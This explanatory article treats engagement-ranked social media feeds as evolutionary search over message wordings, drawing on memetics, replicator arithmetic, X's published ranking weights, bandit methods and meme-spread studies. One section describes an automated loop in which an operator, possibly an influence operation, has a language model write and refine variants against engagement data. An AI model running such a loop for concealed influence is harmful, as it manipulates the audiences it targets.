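# Engagement Ranking as Evolutionary Search for Persuasive Messages

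## What does it mean to call a social media feed an evolutionary search?

Social media platforms hold far more posts than any user could read, so they rely on recommender systems, software that predicts which posts a user will respond to and puts those near the top of the feed. Many large platforms predict engagement, meaning recorded reactions to a post such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time. Ordering a feed by predicted engagement is called engagement ranking. Users copy and reword the posts they see, so successful posts supply much of the material for later ones. Over many rounds, this showing and copying can act like an evolutionary search, a process that finds wordings able to spread without anyone working them out in advance.

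Suppose a town is about to vote on a waste incinerator, and four residents each post that people should vote against it. Each resident picks a different framing (the angle from which a message presents its subject), which gives four variants of one message. The feed starts by showing each variant to 1,000 people.

| Framing | Variant | Further showings per showing, each round | Showings in the fifth round after the start |
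|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | "The incinerator will add £90 a year to your bill." | 0.6 | 78 |
| Fairness | "Why should the east side breathe the whole county's rubbish?" | 0.9 | 590 |
| Ridicule | "Only this council could look at a river and think: chimney." | 1.2 | 2,488 |
| Threat | "They are building it 400 metres from your child's school." | 1.5 | 7,594 |

Parents reply to the school post and forward it to other parents. The recommender system registers the early replies, predicts more of them, and shows the post more widely. Few people react to the post about bills, so it drops in the ranking. The third column gives each variant's fitness, the average number of further showings that one showing produces per round. Modest differences in fitness compound, so by the fifth round the threat variant has about 71 percent of the showings and the cost variant less than 1 percent. Chance can produce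 a similar result. If the cost variant was posted at three in the morning, it may have failed for reasons unrelated to its wording. Change that comes from chance rather than from the variants' traits is called drift.

Meanwhile, readers alter the posts. One adds a photograph of a smokestack to the school variant, and another shortens it to "Not next to our kids". If the photograph draws more replies, most later copies will include it. Within a week the town may be reading a message that none of the four residents wrote and nobody at the platform chose. Its spread doesn't show whether it has changed any voter's mind.

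### Variation, inheritance and selection

An evolutionary process needs items that vary, copies that resemble their originals (inheritance), and traits that cause some variants to be copied more than others (selection). *Evolution in social media*, a chapter of an online textbook, matches these conditions to platform features. A like, a repost or a paid promotion puts the original in front of more people. A quote post, a TikTok duet or an edited screenshot sends out an altered version. In one example from the chapter, the account UberFacts asked people for the most high-risk, low-reward thing they had ever done, and Monica Lewinsky reposted the question, adding only a side-eyes emoji. Readers then spread Lewinsky's version with the emoji, so the copies inherited her change.

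The best-known source for thinking about culture in this way is *Memes*, a chapter of Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976). It introduced the word "meme" for a unit of imitation, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a fashion in clothes. According to the anthropologist Robert Aunger, Dawkins offered the meme as an example of a second replicator, to show that Darwinian copying is not confined to genes, and did not intend to start a new field. One of the chapter's examples is the saddlebacks on an island off New Zealand, where young males learned their songs from neighbours. New songs arose when a bird imitated an old one wrongly, and other birds then copied the mistake accurately for years.

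Dawkins listed three qualities that help a meme succeed: how long its copies last, how many copies it produces, and how faithful they are. The number of copies matters much more than how long any one of them lasts. Memes compete for attention, because a human brain can attend to only one or a few things at once, and for airtime and newspaper columns. Posts in a feed compete even more directly, because only one can be at the top of a screen. Dawkins admitted to being on "shaky ground" about fidelity, because people change ideas when they pass them on. Feeds contain both perfect copies, made by reposting, and looser ones, made by paraphrasing. Critics of memetics doubt that the looser copies preserve enough for selection to build on.

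Dawkins proposed measuring a meme's success by citations for a scientific idea, by the number of people whistling a tune in the street, or by sales figures for a style of shoe. All of these measure how far the meme has spread. "Survival value" here means value for the meme, so a meme can have high survival value without being good for anyone who carries it.

The psychologist Donald Campbell had already proposed a more general formula in 1960, "blind variation and selective retention". He was describing creative thought, in which people produce trial ideas without knowing which will work, then keep the ones that do. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, points out that Campbell took care not to build on Darwin, whom the 1960 article does not cite, and never required the variations to be random. Bickhard and Campbell, in *Variations in Variation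 and Selection*, later argued that this form of explanation applies far beyond biology, wherever one thing comes to fit another.

The word "blind" has caused confusion, which matters here because people who write posts usually know what they want to achieve. Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, separates three meanings. Variation is random if every variant is equally likely, undirected if a variant's usefulness doesn't affect its chance of arising (the biologists' meaning), and unjustified if nobody knows in advance whether a variant will be worthwhile (Campbell's meaning in 1974). Posts written to get reactions are unjustified, because their writers cannot be sure what will catch on, but they are neither random nor undirected. Kronfeldner objects that the "unjustified" meaning is so loose that it covers almost any new idea. That seems right, but the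 evolutionary account of feeds doesn't need the word "blind". By Kronfeldner's analysis, selection still matters as long as what people produce doesn't perfectly match what succeeds.

Simonton measures how far a person can see ahead by the "sightedness" of an idea, *s* = *p* × *u* × *v*, where *p* is the initial probability that the person produces the idea, *u* is how useful it turns out to be, and *v* is how well the person knew its usefulness beforehand. Each factor runs from 0 to 1. If a copywriter readily comes up with a very good slogan (*p* = 0.8, *u* = 0.9) but has only a faint idea that it will beat the alternatives (*v* = 0.2), the slogan's sightedness is about 0.14. Practice may raise *p*, and testing the slogan against the alternatives makes up for a low *v*.

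### What makes it a search

*Universal Selection Theory*, a chapter of *Without Miracles* (Cziko, 1995), describes selection as a search over a landscape. Each position is a possible solution, and its height is how well that solution works. The searcher doesn't know the heights in advance. On some landscapes, a failed trial gives no clue about where to search next. A thief guessing the PIN for a stolen bank card, for example, faces 10,000 possibilities and can't tell a near miss from any other wrong guess. A farmer working out how much fertiliser to use, however, learns from each trial whether to try more or less.

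Selection over many rounds therefore beats plain guessing only where variants that resemble a good one tend to be good too. It can also get stuck before it reaches the best variant. Cziko's example is a drug that lowers blood pressure somewhat at a low dose, hardly at all at a middle dose, and most at a high dose. Anyone who starts at the low dose and adjusts it in small steps, keeping only changes that help, will stop too early. In the incinerator case, endlessly rewording the school post might never lead to a very different argument that would do better.

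If none of the four original posts works, choosing among them leaves nothing more to try. Once people alter the leading post and the feed ranks the altered versions, selection becomes cumulative, which Cziko regards as far more powerful. Cumulative selection needs some variability but not too much, fairly accurate copying, and a fairly stable environment. The need for stability constrains feeds, because a news event or a change to the ranking software can undo the gains from earlier rounds.

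An evolutionary search finds candidates that score well. An engagement-ranked feed scores posts by the reactions they are predicted to get, and an angry reply can count as a reaction just as an approving one does.

### People as parts of the algorithm

The closest technical model for a social media feed of this kind is human-based evolutionary computation. An ordinary genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions in software and scores them. It then produces the next generation from the best candidates by making small changes (mutation) and combining parts of different candidates (recombination). People can score the candidates when no formula can. In the human-based version, people also write new candidates, while the software stores the population and tallies the judgments.

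Cheng and Kosorukoff (2004), in *Interactive One-Max Problem*, explain that designers originally outsourced the writing to humans because nobody then knew how to make a computer recombine natural language. The first such system, the Free Knowledge Exchange of 1998, evolved text messages for collaborative problem solving. Other researchers later used the method with small groups to develop stories and marketing slogans.

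Cheng and Kosorukoff also measured how much faster a search goes when people can alter the options as well as choose among them. Ten people tried to breed the colour white from screens of 16 colours, first by only picking the colours they preferred, then with a slider that also let them adjust colours. On the strictest of three measures, picking alone took 27 generations and picking with adjusting took 11. Time fell by a smaller proportion, from 148 seconds to 104, because adjusting is slow. Since every participant did the picking-only task first, practice may explain part of the gain. Still, the result makes it plausible that readers who reword posts as well as react to them shorten a search considerably.

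A feed differs from this model in important ways. The ten participants knew they were looking for white, whereas users of a feed share no goal and mostly do not think of themselves as judges. Users also see different posts. Visible like counts let early reactions sway later ones, so the reactions are less independent than they look.

The obstacle of 2004 has since disappeared. A language model, software that learns from large amounts of text to produce new text, can reword and recombine sentences. *Interactive Genetic Algorithms* (2025), a blog post, mentions a system in which a language model does the mutation and recombination, and online votes provide the score.

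### Three loops

People who worry about feeds "evolving" persuasive messages often confuse three arrangements that differ in who writes the variants and who wants the result.

In the platform loop, nobody plans the message. Users write and alter posts for their own reasons, and the recommender system shows more of whatever draws reactions. The company chooses the score, but nobody there needs to care which incinerator post spreads most. The choice of score still has consequences. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes content-curating algorithms as powerful cultural gatekeepers that may reinforce certain traits until culture grows more uniform.

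In the campaign loop, staff plan the search. A campaign against the incinerator could write all four variants itself and run an A/B test, an experiment that shows different variants to randomly chosen groups and compares the results, often by click-through rate (clicks divided by the number of times an item was shown). Staff keep the winner, write new versions of it and test again. They also choose how to score the variants, so they could survey people about how they intend to vote, which an engagement-ranked feed does not do by itself.

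In the automated loop, an operator connects a language model to engagement data. The model writes variants, the operator's software posts them and collects the reactions, and the model uses those reactions to write the next batch. The operator might be a shop, a political party or an influence operation, which is an organised effort to shift what a target audience believes or does, often with its source concealed. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) reports the argument of Brinkmann and colleagues (2023) that intelligent machines are changing variation, transmission and selection in culture at once. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) likewise suggests that AI may increasingly mediate all three in a feedback loop. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that once AI systems create, spread and select cultural items, selection may favour items that are easy for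 AI systems to process and pass on, regardless of what people think of them. These arguments are theoretical and don't establish how well any particular operator's loop works.

Messages also pass between the loops. When somebody posts a slogan that a campaign has tested, it enters the platform loop, where strangers can rewrite it into something the campaign never approved.

### Four outcomes and three claims

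When people say that a message "worked", they may mean that it made people stop scrolling and look, that people shared it, that it changed a belief, or that it changed behaviour, such as how someone voted. A message can have some of these effects without the others. A resident may watch a video about the incinerator to the end and find it absurd, or share the joke about the chimney while intending to vote for the plan. Another may be persuaded to oppose the incinerator but stay at home on polling day. *Evolution in social media* lists motives for sharing that don't require believing the message, including finding a post funny, finding it horrible, and expecting a repost to make one look smart.

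Platforms routinely record attention and sharing. Belief change is harder to measure because it requires comparing people who saw a message with a control group that did not. This comparison estimates the persuasion effect, which is the change in a belief or vote intention that the message causes. Measuring behaviour usually requires records from outside the platform, such as turnout or sales. Clicks and shares therefore often serve as a proxy, an easily measured quantity used in place of the one that matters.

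The thesis that feeds evolve persuasive messages contains three claims, and each can be false while the others hold.

The selection claim is that a variant's traits affect how much engagement it gets. This would be false if luck or the author's follower count determined nearly all engagement.

The persuasion claim is that the variants that survive this sorting persuade better or withstand resistance better. Resistance is whatever stops a message from spreading or persuading, whether disbelief, counter-argument, correction or moderation. Strong selection does not guarantee that the claim is true, since the school post could win every round without changing any votes. A change can also help a post withstand resistance without making it more convincing, as when a misspelling gets it past a moderation filter.

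The automation claim is that generative models make the process larger and faster. This could be true even if the persuasion claim is false, and the models would then produce a lot of text that people notice and share but that convinces few of them. The automation claim could also be false even if the other two claims are true. A model can write a thousand variants in the time a resident takes to write one, but people still have to see each variant before anyone knows how it did.

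## How does ranking by engagement select among versions of a message?

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code that orders its "For You" feed, so anyone who wants to test the selection claim can start there. A release in May 2026 set out the stages of ranking, and another on 13 August added the weight given to each kind of reaction. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) that the large platforms' ranking systems have far more similarities than differences.

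### From a post to a place in the feed

When a user opens the feed, the software first gathers candidate posts. As X (2026) describes it, a component called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another, Phoenix, searches everybody else's posts. Phoenix converts the user's past reactions into a long list of numbers, does the same for every post, and retrieves the posts whose lists best match the user's. Filters then drop posts that are too old, that contain words the user has muted, or that the user has already seen. The filter for seen posts means a user will rarely see the same post twice, but a reworded version of the message counts as a new post and can get through.

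Phoenix next predicts what the user would do with each candidate. X's May documentation lists 15 possible actions, from liking a post to reporting it. By August the number of predictions had grown to about sixty, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of that month's code. The model scores each post separately, so the score doesn't depend on which other posts are in the batch. The software then sorts the few thousand candidates by score, which makes a post's place in the feed depend on how the others scored, and 35 posts reach the user.

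To get the score, the software multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of the action)

*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, lists the August weights. A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a follow 4. A reply, a quote and a direct message each had a weight of 5, and copying the link had a weight of 20. The table applies five of these weights to two of the incinerator posts, with invented probabilities for one viewer.

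| Action | Weight | Cost post: probability | Cost post: points | School post: probability | School post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 6% | 0.030 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.4% | 0.020 | 2% | 0.100 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.4% | 0.080 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.05% | −0.022 | 0.1% | −0.043 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.002 | 0.005% | −0.012 |
| Total | | | 0.046 | | 0.145 |

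This viewer is more likely to like the cost post, but the school post scores about three times as high because the viewer is more likely to argue in its comments or send someone the link.

These weights multiply the probability that a given viewer will act, and do not count actions that have already happened. X added this clarification to the code on 14 August. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a very large weight to affect the score at all. People misread the weights almost at once, dividing 234 by 0.5 to claim that one report cancels 468 likes. Social Media Today's *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (2026) also described the weights as points per action.

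The system then adjusts the summed score. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 percent of its score and a third keeps 43.75 percent. Posts by accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75 percent. A later step penalises posts that closely resemble others in the set, so near-identical variants of the school post can lower each other's scores. Selection therefore acts on who posts a message as well as how it is worded, and the same sentence can do well from one account and badly from another.

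In 2018 Facebook began to rank posts by a similar score, "meaningful social interactions", a weighted sum of the predicted chances that a user would like, comment on or reshare a post, adjusted for how close the user was to the author. Narayanan, working partly from documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked, reports that a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. In 2019 Facebook found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5.

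Cutting the weight of a reshare from 30 to 1.5 can reverse which variant wins. Suppose one variant has a 5 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reshare, and another has 12 percent and 0.2 percent. If a like counts as 1, the first variant wins under the old weight by 0.35 to 0.18. Under the new weight the second wins by 0.123 to 0.065, although neither the messages nor the readers have changed. Comments kept a high weight in 2020, and Narayanan suspects that the cut gave a further advantage to posts that provoke comments.

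### First showings and retraining

A new post has no reactions yet, so the prediction has to be based on how similar users reacted to similar posts. At first, posts count as similar mostly because their content is alike. As reactions come in, similarity depends increasingly on whether the same sort of people reacted to both posts.

The software can test a prediction only by showing the post to somebody. To allow for this, X's August code could lift one post at a time to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place in a feed, if the post had fewer than 1,000 showings and its author had fewer than 1,000 followers. Engineers elsewhere work on the same problem, and *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) proposes a system for distributing first showings among new items.

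The reactions then become training data for the next version of the model. When Twitter published its code in 2023, it left out the trained models, and Narayanan's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out that the ranking rules were in those models, not in the code. The August 2026 release also includes the code for training Phoenix, with synthetic data so that outsiders can run it.

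After the ranking model is retrained, a message can benefit from the success of similar earlier messages even if nobody copied them. If many parents reply to the school post, the next model may predict more replies for other posts about danger to children, including posts by people who never saw the original.

### The arithmetic of selection

Biologists use the replicator equation to work out how the shares of competing variants change from one round to the next:

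new share = old share × fitness ÷ average fitness

A variant's share grows only while its fitness is above the average for all variants. This average weights each variant's fitness by its current share.

Suppose framings A, B and C of a message start with 90, 9 and 1 percent of showings, and have fitness 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5. In the first round the average fitness is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.09 × 1.2 + 0.01 × 1.5 = 1.023. C's new share is 1 percent × 1.5 ÷ 1.023, or about 1.5 percent. Repeating the calculation gives these shares:

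| Rounds completed | A (fitness 1.0) | B (fitness 1.2) | C (fitness 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 88.0% | 10.6% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 75.0% | 18.7% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 44.2% | 27.4% | 28.4% |
| 12 | 30.0% | 26.7% | 43.3% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 9.2% | 88.4% |

C passes B after 10 rounds and A after 12. After 6 rounds, the feed is still mostly A, and an observer might dismiss C. B grows until round 11, when it has about 27.5 percent of showings. It then shrinks because the spread of C has pushed the average fitness above B's own, which stays at 1.2.

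Small advantages take longer to produce large differences in reach. Narayanan says that if one piece of content is 10 percent more engaging than another, compounding could give it a hundred times the reach. With a 10 percent advantage in fitness per round, a hundredfold difference takes about 48 rounds.

The equation describes each variant's share of the conversation, but not the conversation's total size. If every variant has a fitness below 1, one can gain share even as the conversation shrinks. Moving a variant's fitness across 1 can change its reach greatly. In a simulation by Narayanan, cutting users' chance of seeing a post by 10 percent hardly changed how far it spread, while cutting it by 20 percent reduced its reach tenfold.

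It also assumes perfect copying, whereas people reword what they pass on. In 1970 George Price, an American working on population genetics in London, published an equation that covers both selection and rewording:

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

Here *z* is any measurable trait, such as how alarming readers find a message, *w* is fitness, a bar marks an average, and Δ marks a change over one round. In words, average fitness times the change in the average trait equals the covariance of fitness with the trait, plus the average of fitness times the change in the trait during copying. The covariance term measures selection among variants, and it is positive when more alarming variants tend to have higher fitness. The second term measures systematic change in copying, such as people's tendency to exaggerate or soften what they repeat.

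Suppose readers rate A, B and C at 2, 4 and 8 on a ten-point scale of alarm. In the first round, selection raises the average rating by only about 0.06 points, because nearly all showings are still of A. If people soften each message by 0.1 points when they copy it, the average falls, even though the feed favours alarm. After ten rounds the three framings are well mixed, so selection adds about 0.43 points in the next round and the average rises despite the softening.

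The Price equation is true by definition, so it predicts nothing by itself, but it is a useful reminder that a trend can have more than one cause. If posts about the incinerator grow more alarming every week, the feed may be selecting alarming variants, or people may be exaggerating when they repeat them. A researcher has to know which post each copy came from to tell these explanations apart.

### Bandits

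A ranker that always shows the variant that has done best so far may never give a good variant another chance after a bad start. Statisticians study this as the multi-armed bandit problem. The name refers to a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts, who must divide a limited number of pulls between learning which machine pays best and playing the one that looks best so far. Bandit methods shift traffic towards variants that are doing well but keep sending some to the rest, whereas a standard A/B test keeps the split fixed until the end.

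The simplest method, ε-greedy, usually shows the variant with the highest success rate so far, but picks one at random in a small share of showings, such as one in ten. Upper-confidence-bound methods rank each variant by the highest success rate that is still plausible given its data, which favours variants with little data. Thompson sampling randomly draws a plausible success rate for each variant and shows the variant with the highest draw. The range of plausible rates narrows as data come in, so weak variants are shown less and less often.

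X's August code included an optional bandit that drew plausible like rates in this way to choose which new post to try, but it was off by default. X has since changed its trial slot. Peter Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by about the start of December 2026 the slot was open to accounts with up to 50,000 followers, and that early likes decided which new post filled it.

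*Bandits for Recommender Systems* recommends these methods for news, ads and tweets, where new items arrive too quickly for engineers to wait for the next retraining. Su and colleagues (2023) note that upper-confidence-bound methods and Thompson sampling provably lose less in the long run than always choosing the leader, but that it is hard to measure whether this benefit carries over to a real industrial system.

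One learning method has exactly the form of the replicator equation. The multiplicative-weights rule gives each option a weight, multiplies that weight every round by 1 + η × payoff, and divides the traffic in proportion to the weights. The number η (eta) sets how sharply traffic responds to payoffs. In terms of shares, the rule is:

new share = old share × (1 + η × payoff) ÷ average of (1 + η × payoff)

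This rule is the replicator equation with fitness equal to 1 + η × payoff. If η is 0.5 and the three framings earn payoffs of 0, 0.4 and 1, their fitness values are 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5, and the rule reproduces the table of shares above.

Computer scientists have proved that multiplicative weights, with a suitable η and enough rounds, achieves an average payoff almost as high as the best single option would have. Because of the match, a feed that roughly follows the replicator equation gets some of this efficiency without anyone running a test, though only at producing whatever the payoff measures. The basic rule uses the payoff of every option in every round, but a feed collects reactions only to what it has shown. A bandit version called Exp3 compensates by dividing each observed payoff by the probability of showing that option.

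### How luck can beat quality

The replicator equation leaves out drift, which matters most while a variant is rare. Suppose C begins as a single post, and the number of copies each post inspires varies by chance around an average of 1.5 (a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent random events). The line then dies out about 42 percent of the time, even though C has the highest fitness of the three. If ten people post C independently, the chance that all ten lines die out is about 0.02 percent.

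Luck also matters when being popular makes something more popular. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, showed this by running the same market several times. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by little-known bands to 14,341 people, most of whom came from a website popular with teenagers. Visitors could listen to, rate and download the songs. Some visitors could not see what others had chosen, and the researchers used each song's share of downloads in this independent group as the measure of its quality. They randomly assigned the other visitors to eight separate "worlds". In each world, visitors could see how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song, and all the counts began at zero.

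The researchers ran the experiment twice. The songs appeared first in a grid in random order, then in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which is closer to a ranked feed. In both versions, the worlds with visible counts had bigger hits and bigger flops than the independent group, and a song's success varied more from one world to another. Both effects were stronger in the ranked column. The song "Lockdown" by 52metro came 26th of 48 on quality, but it finished first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still had some effect, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

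Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, then deceived people by reversing the popularity order partway through, so that the least downloaded songs appeared to be the most downloaded. For most songs the false popularity became real, though the very best songs tended to recover.

On a real platform, when the school post beats the other three, nobody can rerun the week to see whether it would win again. The size of the Music Lab effect may not carry over, because songs are not political messages and X's published score does not count existing likes the way Music Lab displayed downloads. But evidence from Twitter also suggests that wording explains little of a post's reach. Narayanan cites Martin and colleagues (2016), who tried to predict retweets from information available at the moment of posting. Their best model explained no more than half of the variation, and it did hardly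 better than a model that ignored the tweet's content and used only information about the author. This weakens any claim that the better wording usually wins, but selection can still work with small advantages if many people post the variants independently over many rounds, so that luck averages out.

### Where the comparison with biology breaks down

A ranker chooses which messages to show by forecasting engagement, whereas natural selection acts on actual survival and reproduction. The ranker is like a cattle breeder who picks calves by their pedigree. A variant that resembles earlier successes gets shown more from the start, and an unfamiliar one may be shown too few times to reveal that its forecast was too low. The ranking also partly shapes the feedback, because people pay more attention to whatever is near the top.

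The forecasts are rough for any one person. According to Narayanan, users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1 percent of the posts recommended to them, and even on TikTok the figure is a little over 5 percent. Recommendation is much more accurate in aggregate, so a variant's fitness in a feed is something like an average over thousands of weak guesses about different people.

The ranker also keeps changing, and fitness changes with it. Each retraining alters the predictions, and engineers adjust the weights between retrainings. According to Mick, X moved the weight on "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by about the start of December, with three other values in between. The weight on a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty measured in likes has fallen since August, from about 86 to 79, although Mick reads the latest step as a heavier penalty. X has also started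 to label posts that fish for replies, and it says in its description of the label that predicted replies to such posts don't count in the ranking. Mick could not confirm that this rule was already in force.

Environments also change in biology, as when predators and prey adapt to each other, but a company can change its ranker overnight. Suppose that, after eight rounds of the three-framing example, a newly trained model cuts C's fitness from 1.5 to 1.1. C then never catches B, and B takes the lead in round 13, though its wording hasn't changed.

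## Do messages online really vary, inherit and compete?

The best data on this question come from Facebook between April 2009 and October 2011. In April 2009 Facebook raised the length limit on status updates, so a post could hold a whole story plus a request to repost it. There was no share button yet, so people had to copy and paste a post or retype it to pass it on, and some changed it in the process. *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (Adamic, Lento and colleagues, 2014) followed 4,087 of these texts through more than 460 million posts.

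### Copies of copies on Facebook

The researchers grouped similar texts into families, which they call memes, and then worked out who had copied whom. If a user posted exactly what a friend had posted earlier, they counted the post as a copy. If the wording differed from everything the user's friends had posted, they counted it as a mutation of the closest earlier version among those friends' posts. They measured closeness by the smallest number of characters that must be deleted and added to turn one version into the other, so changing "thinks that" to "agrees that" counts as ten, five deleted and five added. The method tends to underestimate mutation, because the real source may have been a version less similar to the post.

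One meme began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care" and asked readers who agreed to post it for the rest of the day. People posted that exact version more than 470,000 times. Across all versions of the meme, 89 percent of copies were exact and 11 percent introduced a change. Somebody replaced "the rest of the day" with "the next 24 hours", and later posts on that branch of the family tree kept the new phrase. Changes accumulated, so texts further down a line of copying usually differed more from the original. Some of this pattern comes from the method, which uses similarity to draw the tree, but it draws links only between friends, and both variation and inheritance appear real in these data.

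Selection is harder to establish. A few variants of each meme had very many copies and most had hardly any. In 121 of the 123 largest memes, popularity followed a power law with an exponent of about 2, which means that variants with ten times as many copies were about a hundred times rarer. Adamic and colleagues show that a process in which no wording is better than any other gives the same pattern, so the pattern alone does not show that the most copied variants were better worded.

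This is the Yule process, which the statistician Udny Yule described in 1925 to explain why some genera contain so many more species than others. It starts with one copy of one variant. Every existing copy, whatever its wording, has the same chance of producing a new copy in the next moment. With a small fixed probability the new copy contains a change and founds a new variant. A variant with 1,000 copies therefore gains new ones about 1,000 times as fast as a variant with a single copy, and early variants build up huge leads. If mutation is rare and the process runs for a long time, the result is:

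share of variants with exactly *y* copies = 1 ÷ (*y* × (*y* + 1))

Half of all variants have one copy, one in a hundred has at least 100, and one in ten thousand has at least 10,000. A meme with 100,000 variants should therefore have about ten with at least 10,000 copies each, through luck and an early start.

Under this process, popularity should also be less unequal in memes that mutate more, since frequent changes stop any one wording from accumulating copies. Across 876 memes that spread mainly between friends, the correlation between mutation rate and inequality was −0.97. Other processes can produce similar patterns, so the fit doesn't prove that all variants were equally likely to be copied. But Adamic and colleagues conclude that most changes were neutral, which makes drift the main explanation for which variants became common. They also found that popular variants mutated as readily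 as unpopular ones and that mutation rates stayed constant over time, so the memes were not settling on a best wording. These findings fit poorly with the idea of a feed as a search that steadily improves a message.

Some changes seemed to help. The researchers compared variants of the same meme with and without a given four-word phrase.

| Phrase | Average copies, relative to variants without it | Memes containing it |
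|---|---|---|
| "see how many people" | 2.85 times | 25 |
| "paste if you agree" | 2.84 times | 25 |
| "please post this as" | 2.59 times | 23 |
| "your status to show" | 1.94 times | 28 |
| "proud to be a" | 1.79 times | 20 |

In 144 memes, at least one variant used a taunt of the form "95% of you won't copy this, but the 5% who care will". Variants with the taunt averaged 10.98 copies, compared with 7.05 overall. Variants that had accidentally picked up text from Facebook's buttons were only a quarter as popular as those without it. These comparisons don't control for a variant's age or who posted it, and older variants have more copies even without selection. Still, the same kinds of phrase, requests to copy and appeals to identity, did well in many unrelated memes, which is hard to explain by luck. None of these phrases gives a reader a reason to believe anything, so the results are evidence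 about sharing rather than persuasion.

The health care meme also adapted to different audiences. The researchers placed users on a scale from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative) by the political views listed on their profiles. The average was −0.87 for people who posted the original wording, 0.22 for those who posted a version saying that no one should be without a beer because they cannot afford one, and 0.97 for those who posted a version attacking government taxes. Of the 61,979 users who posted a version that was not about health care, 93 percent had a friend who had posted a health care version. The variants reached readers the original could not have reached, though probably because people rewrote them with those readers in mind.

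*The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) objects that copying and pasting made little sense once Facebook had a share button. The 11 percent mutation rate is indeed a poor guide to current platforms, where users can share an exact copy with one click but must make a deliberate effort to change it.

### Viral posts without better messages

Popularity on Twitter was even more unequal than the Yule process allows. *Competition among memes in a world with limited attention* (Weng, Flammini and colleagues, 2012) explains this by simulating users on a network scaled down from Twitter's. Each user has a list of recent posts, and each post belongs to one meme. Users send out new memes or pass on ones they have received, and posts drop off the list after a limited time. No meme is more appealing than any other, yet a few go viral and most disappear,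 much as in the team's data on 120 million retweets. According to *Whether tweets live or die depends more on network, competition for attention* (2012), Indiana University's account of the research, the simulation no longer matched the data if the team left out either the network or the limit on attention.

*Competition-induced criticality in a model of meme popularity* (Gleeson, Ward and colleagues, 2013) presents a simpler version that makes the reason easier to see. Each user has a screen that holds one meme. At every step, a randomly chosen user either invents a new meme, with a small probability, or retweets the one on their screen. Either way, the meme replaces whatever was on the followers' screens. Every new copy displaces an old one, so the average meme gains screens exactly as fast as it loses them. In the earlier terms, every meme has a fitness of 1. Mathematicians call this a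 critical branching process, which tends to produce many tiny cascades and a few gigantic ones. The exponent is 1.5, close to what researchers have measured for hashtags, YouTube views and baby names. This means that memes ten times as popular are about 32 times rarer, compared with a hundred times rarer for an exponent of 2.

Suppose the four incinerator posts were equally appealing and each began on a quarter of the town's screens. If nobody posted anything new, chance alone would eventually put one of them on every screen. Each post would have a one in four chance of taking over, and people would credit the winner's wording even though it had made no difference.

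The headline of the Indiana University account overstates the finding by saying that the network and competition matter more than the message. According to the text beneath it, the scientists did not find that the message played no role. Their model shows that differences in appeal are not needed to explain the overall pattern of popularity, but such differences could still exist. The team's best-known follow-up, on low-quality information, does not settle the matter either. It was retracted in January 2019 because of a software bug and a discrepancy in the modelling, according to an editor's note on Akpan's *Study retracted* (2017).

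A viral post is therefore weak evidence of selection, because some post would have gone viral anyway. Filippo Menczer, one of the model's authors, told Network Computing that anyone explaining a success has to ask whether "someone was going to win" regardless. *Effects of Network Structure, Competition and Memory Time on Social Spreading Phenomena* describes a later model of this kind as a "null model", and such models are a sensible baseline for testing claims of selection.

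Repeated wins are much better evidence. Suppose somebody predicts that the threat framing will win, and it then beats the other three in at least eight of ten towns where residents post independently. If all four framings were equal, the chance of this would be about 1 in 2,400. The Music Lab experiment used this design, with eight separate worlds. An A/B test is even better, because the author and the time of day can't explain the difference.

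Without an experiment, researchers can simulate several ways of copying and check which best reproduces the real counts. According to Acerbi's *Digital Culture* (2023), Carrignon and colleagues (2019) did this for true and false rumours on Twitter. They found no sign of the copying preferences they tested for, and a model in which people copy without any preference fitted the retweets better.

### What retelling does to a message

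Messages can also change in a consistent direction when nobody is choosing between versions. Psychologists study this with transmission chains, in which one person reads a story and retells it from memory, the next person retells that version, and so on. People in these chains tend to preserve negative events better than positive ones.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, repeated five transmission chain experiments with ChatGPT-3 in place of people. They asked the model to shorten a story, then to shorten its own summary, for three steps, with five chains per experiment. The model kept the same kinds of material that people keep. The bias was small for gender stereotypes, where the model retained about 6 percentage points more of the details that fit the stereotype than of those that did not. It was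 largest for threats, at about 52 points. Given a report on a running shoe, the model kept warnings such as that the strap could cause sprained ankles, and tended to drop milder complaints, such as that the fabric might smell. When a story included ambiguous details, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, which could be help or theft, the summaries mostly gave them a negative meaning.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute these biases to the training text, written by people who share them. The first summary alone produced most of the change. The study covers one prompt and one model from January 2023, and later results look different.

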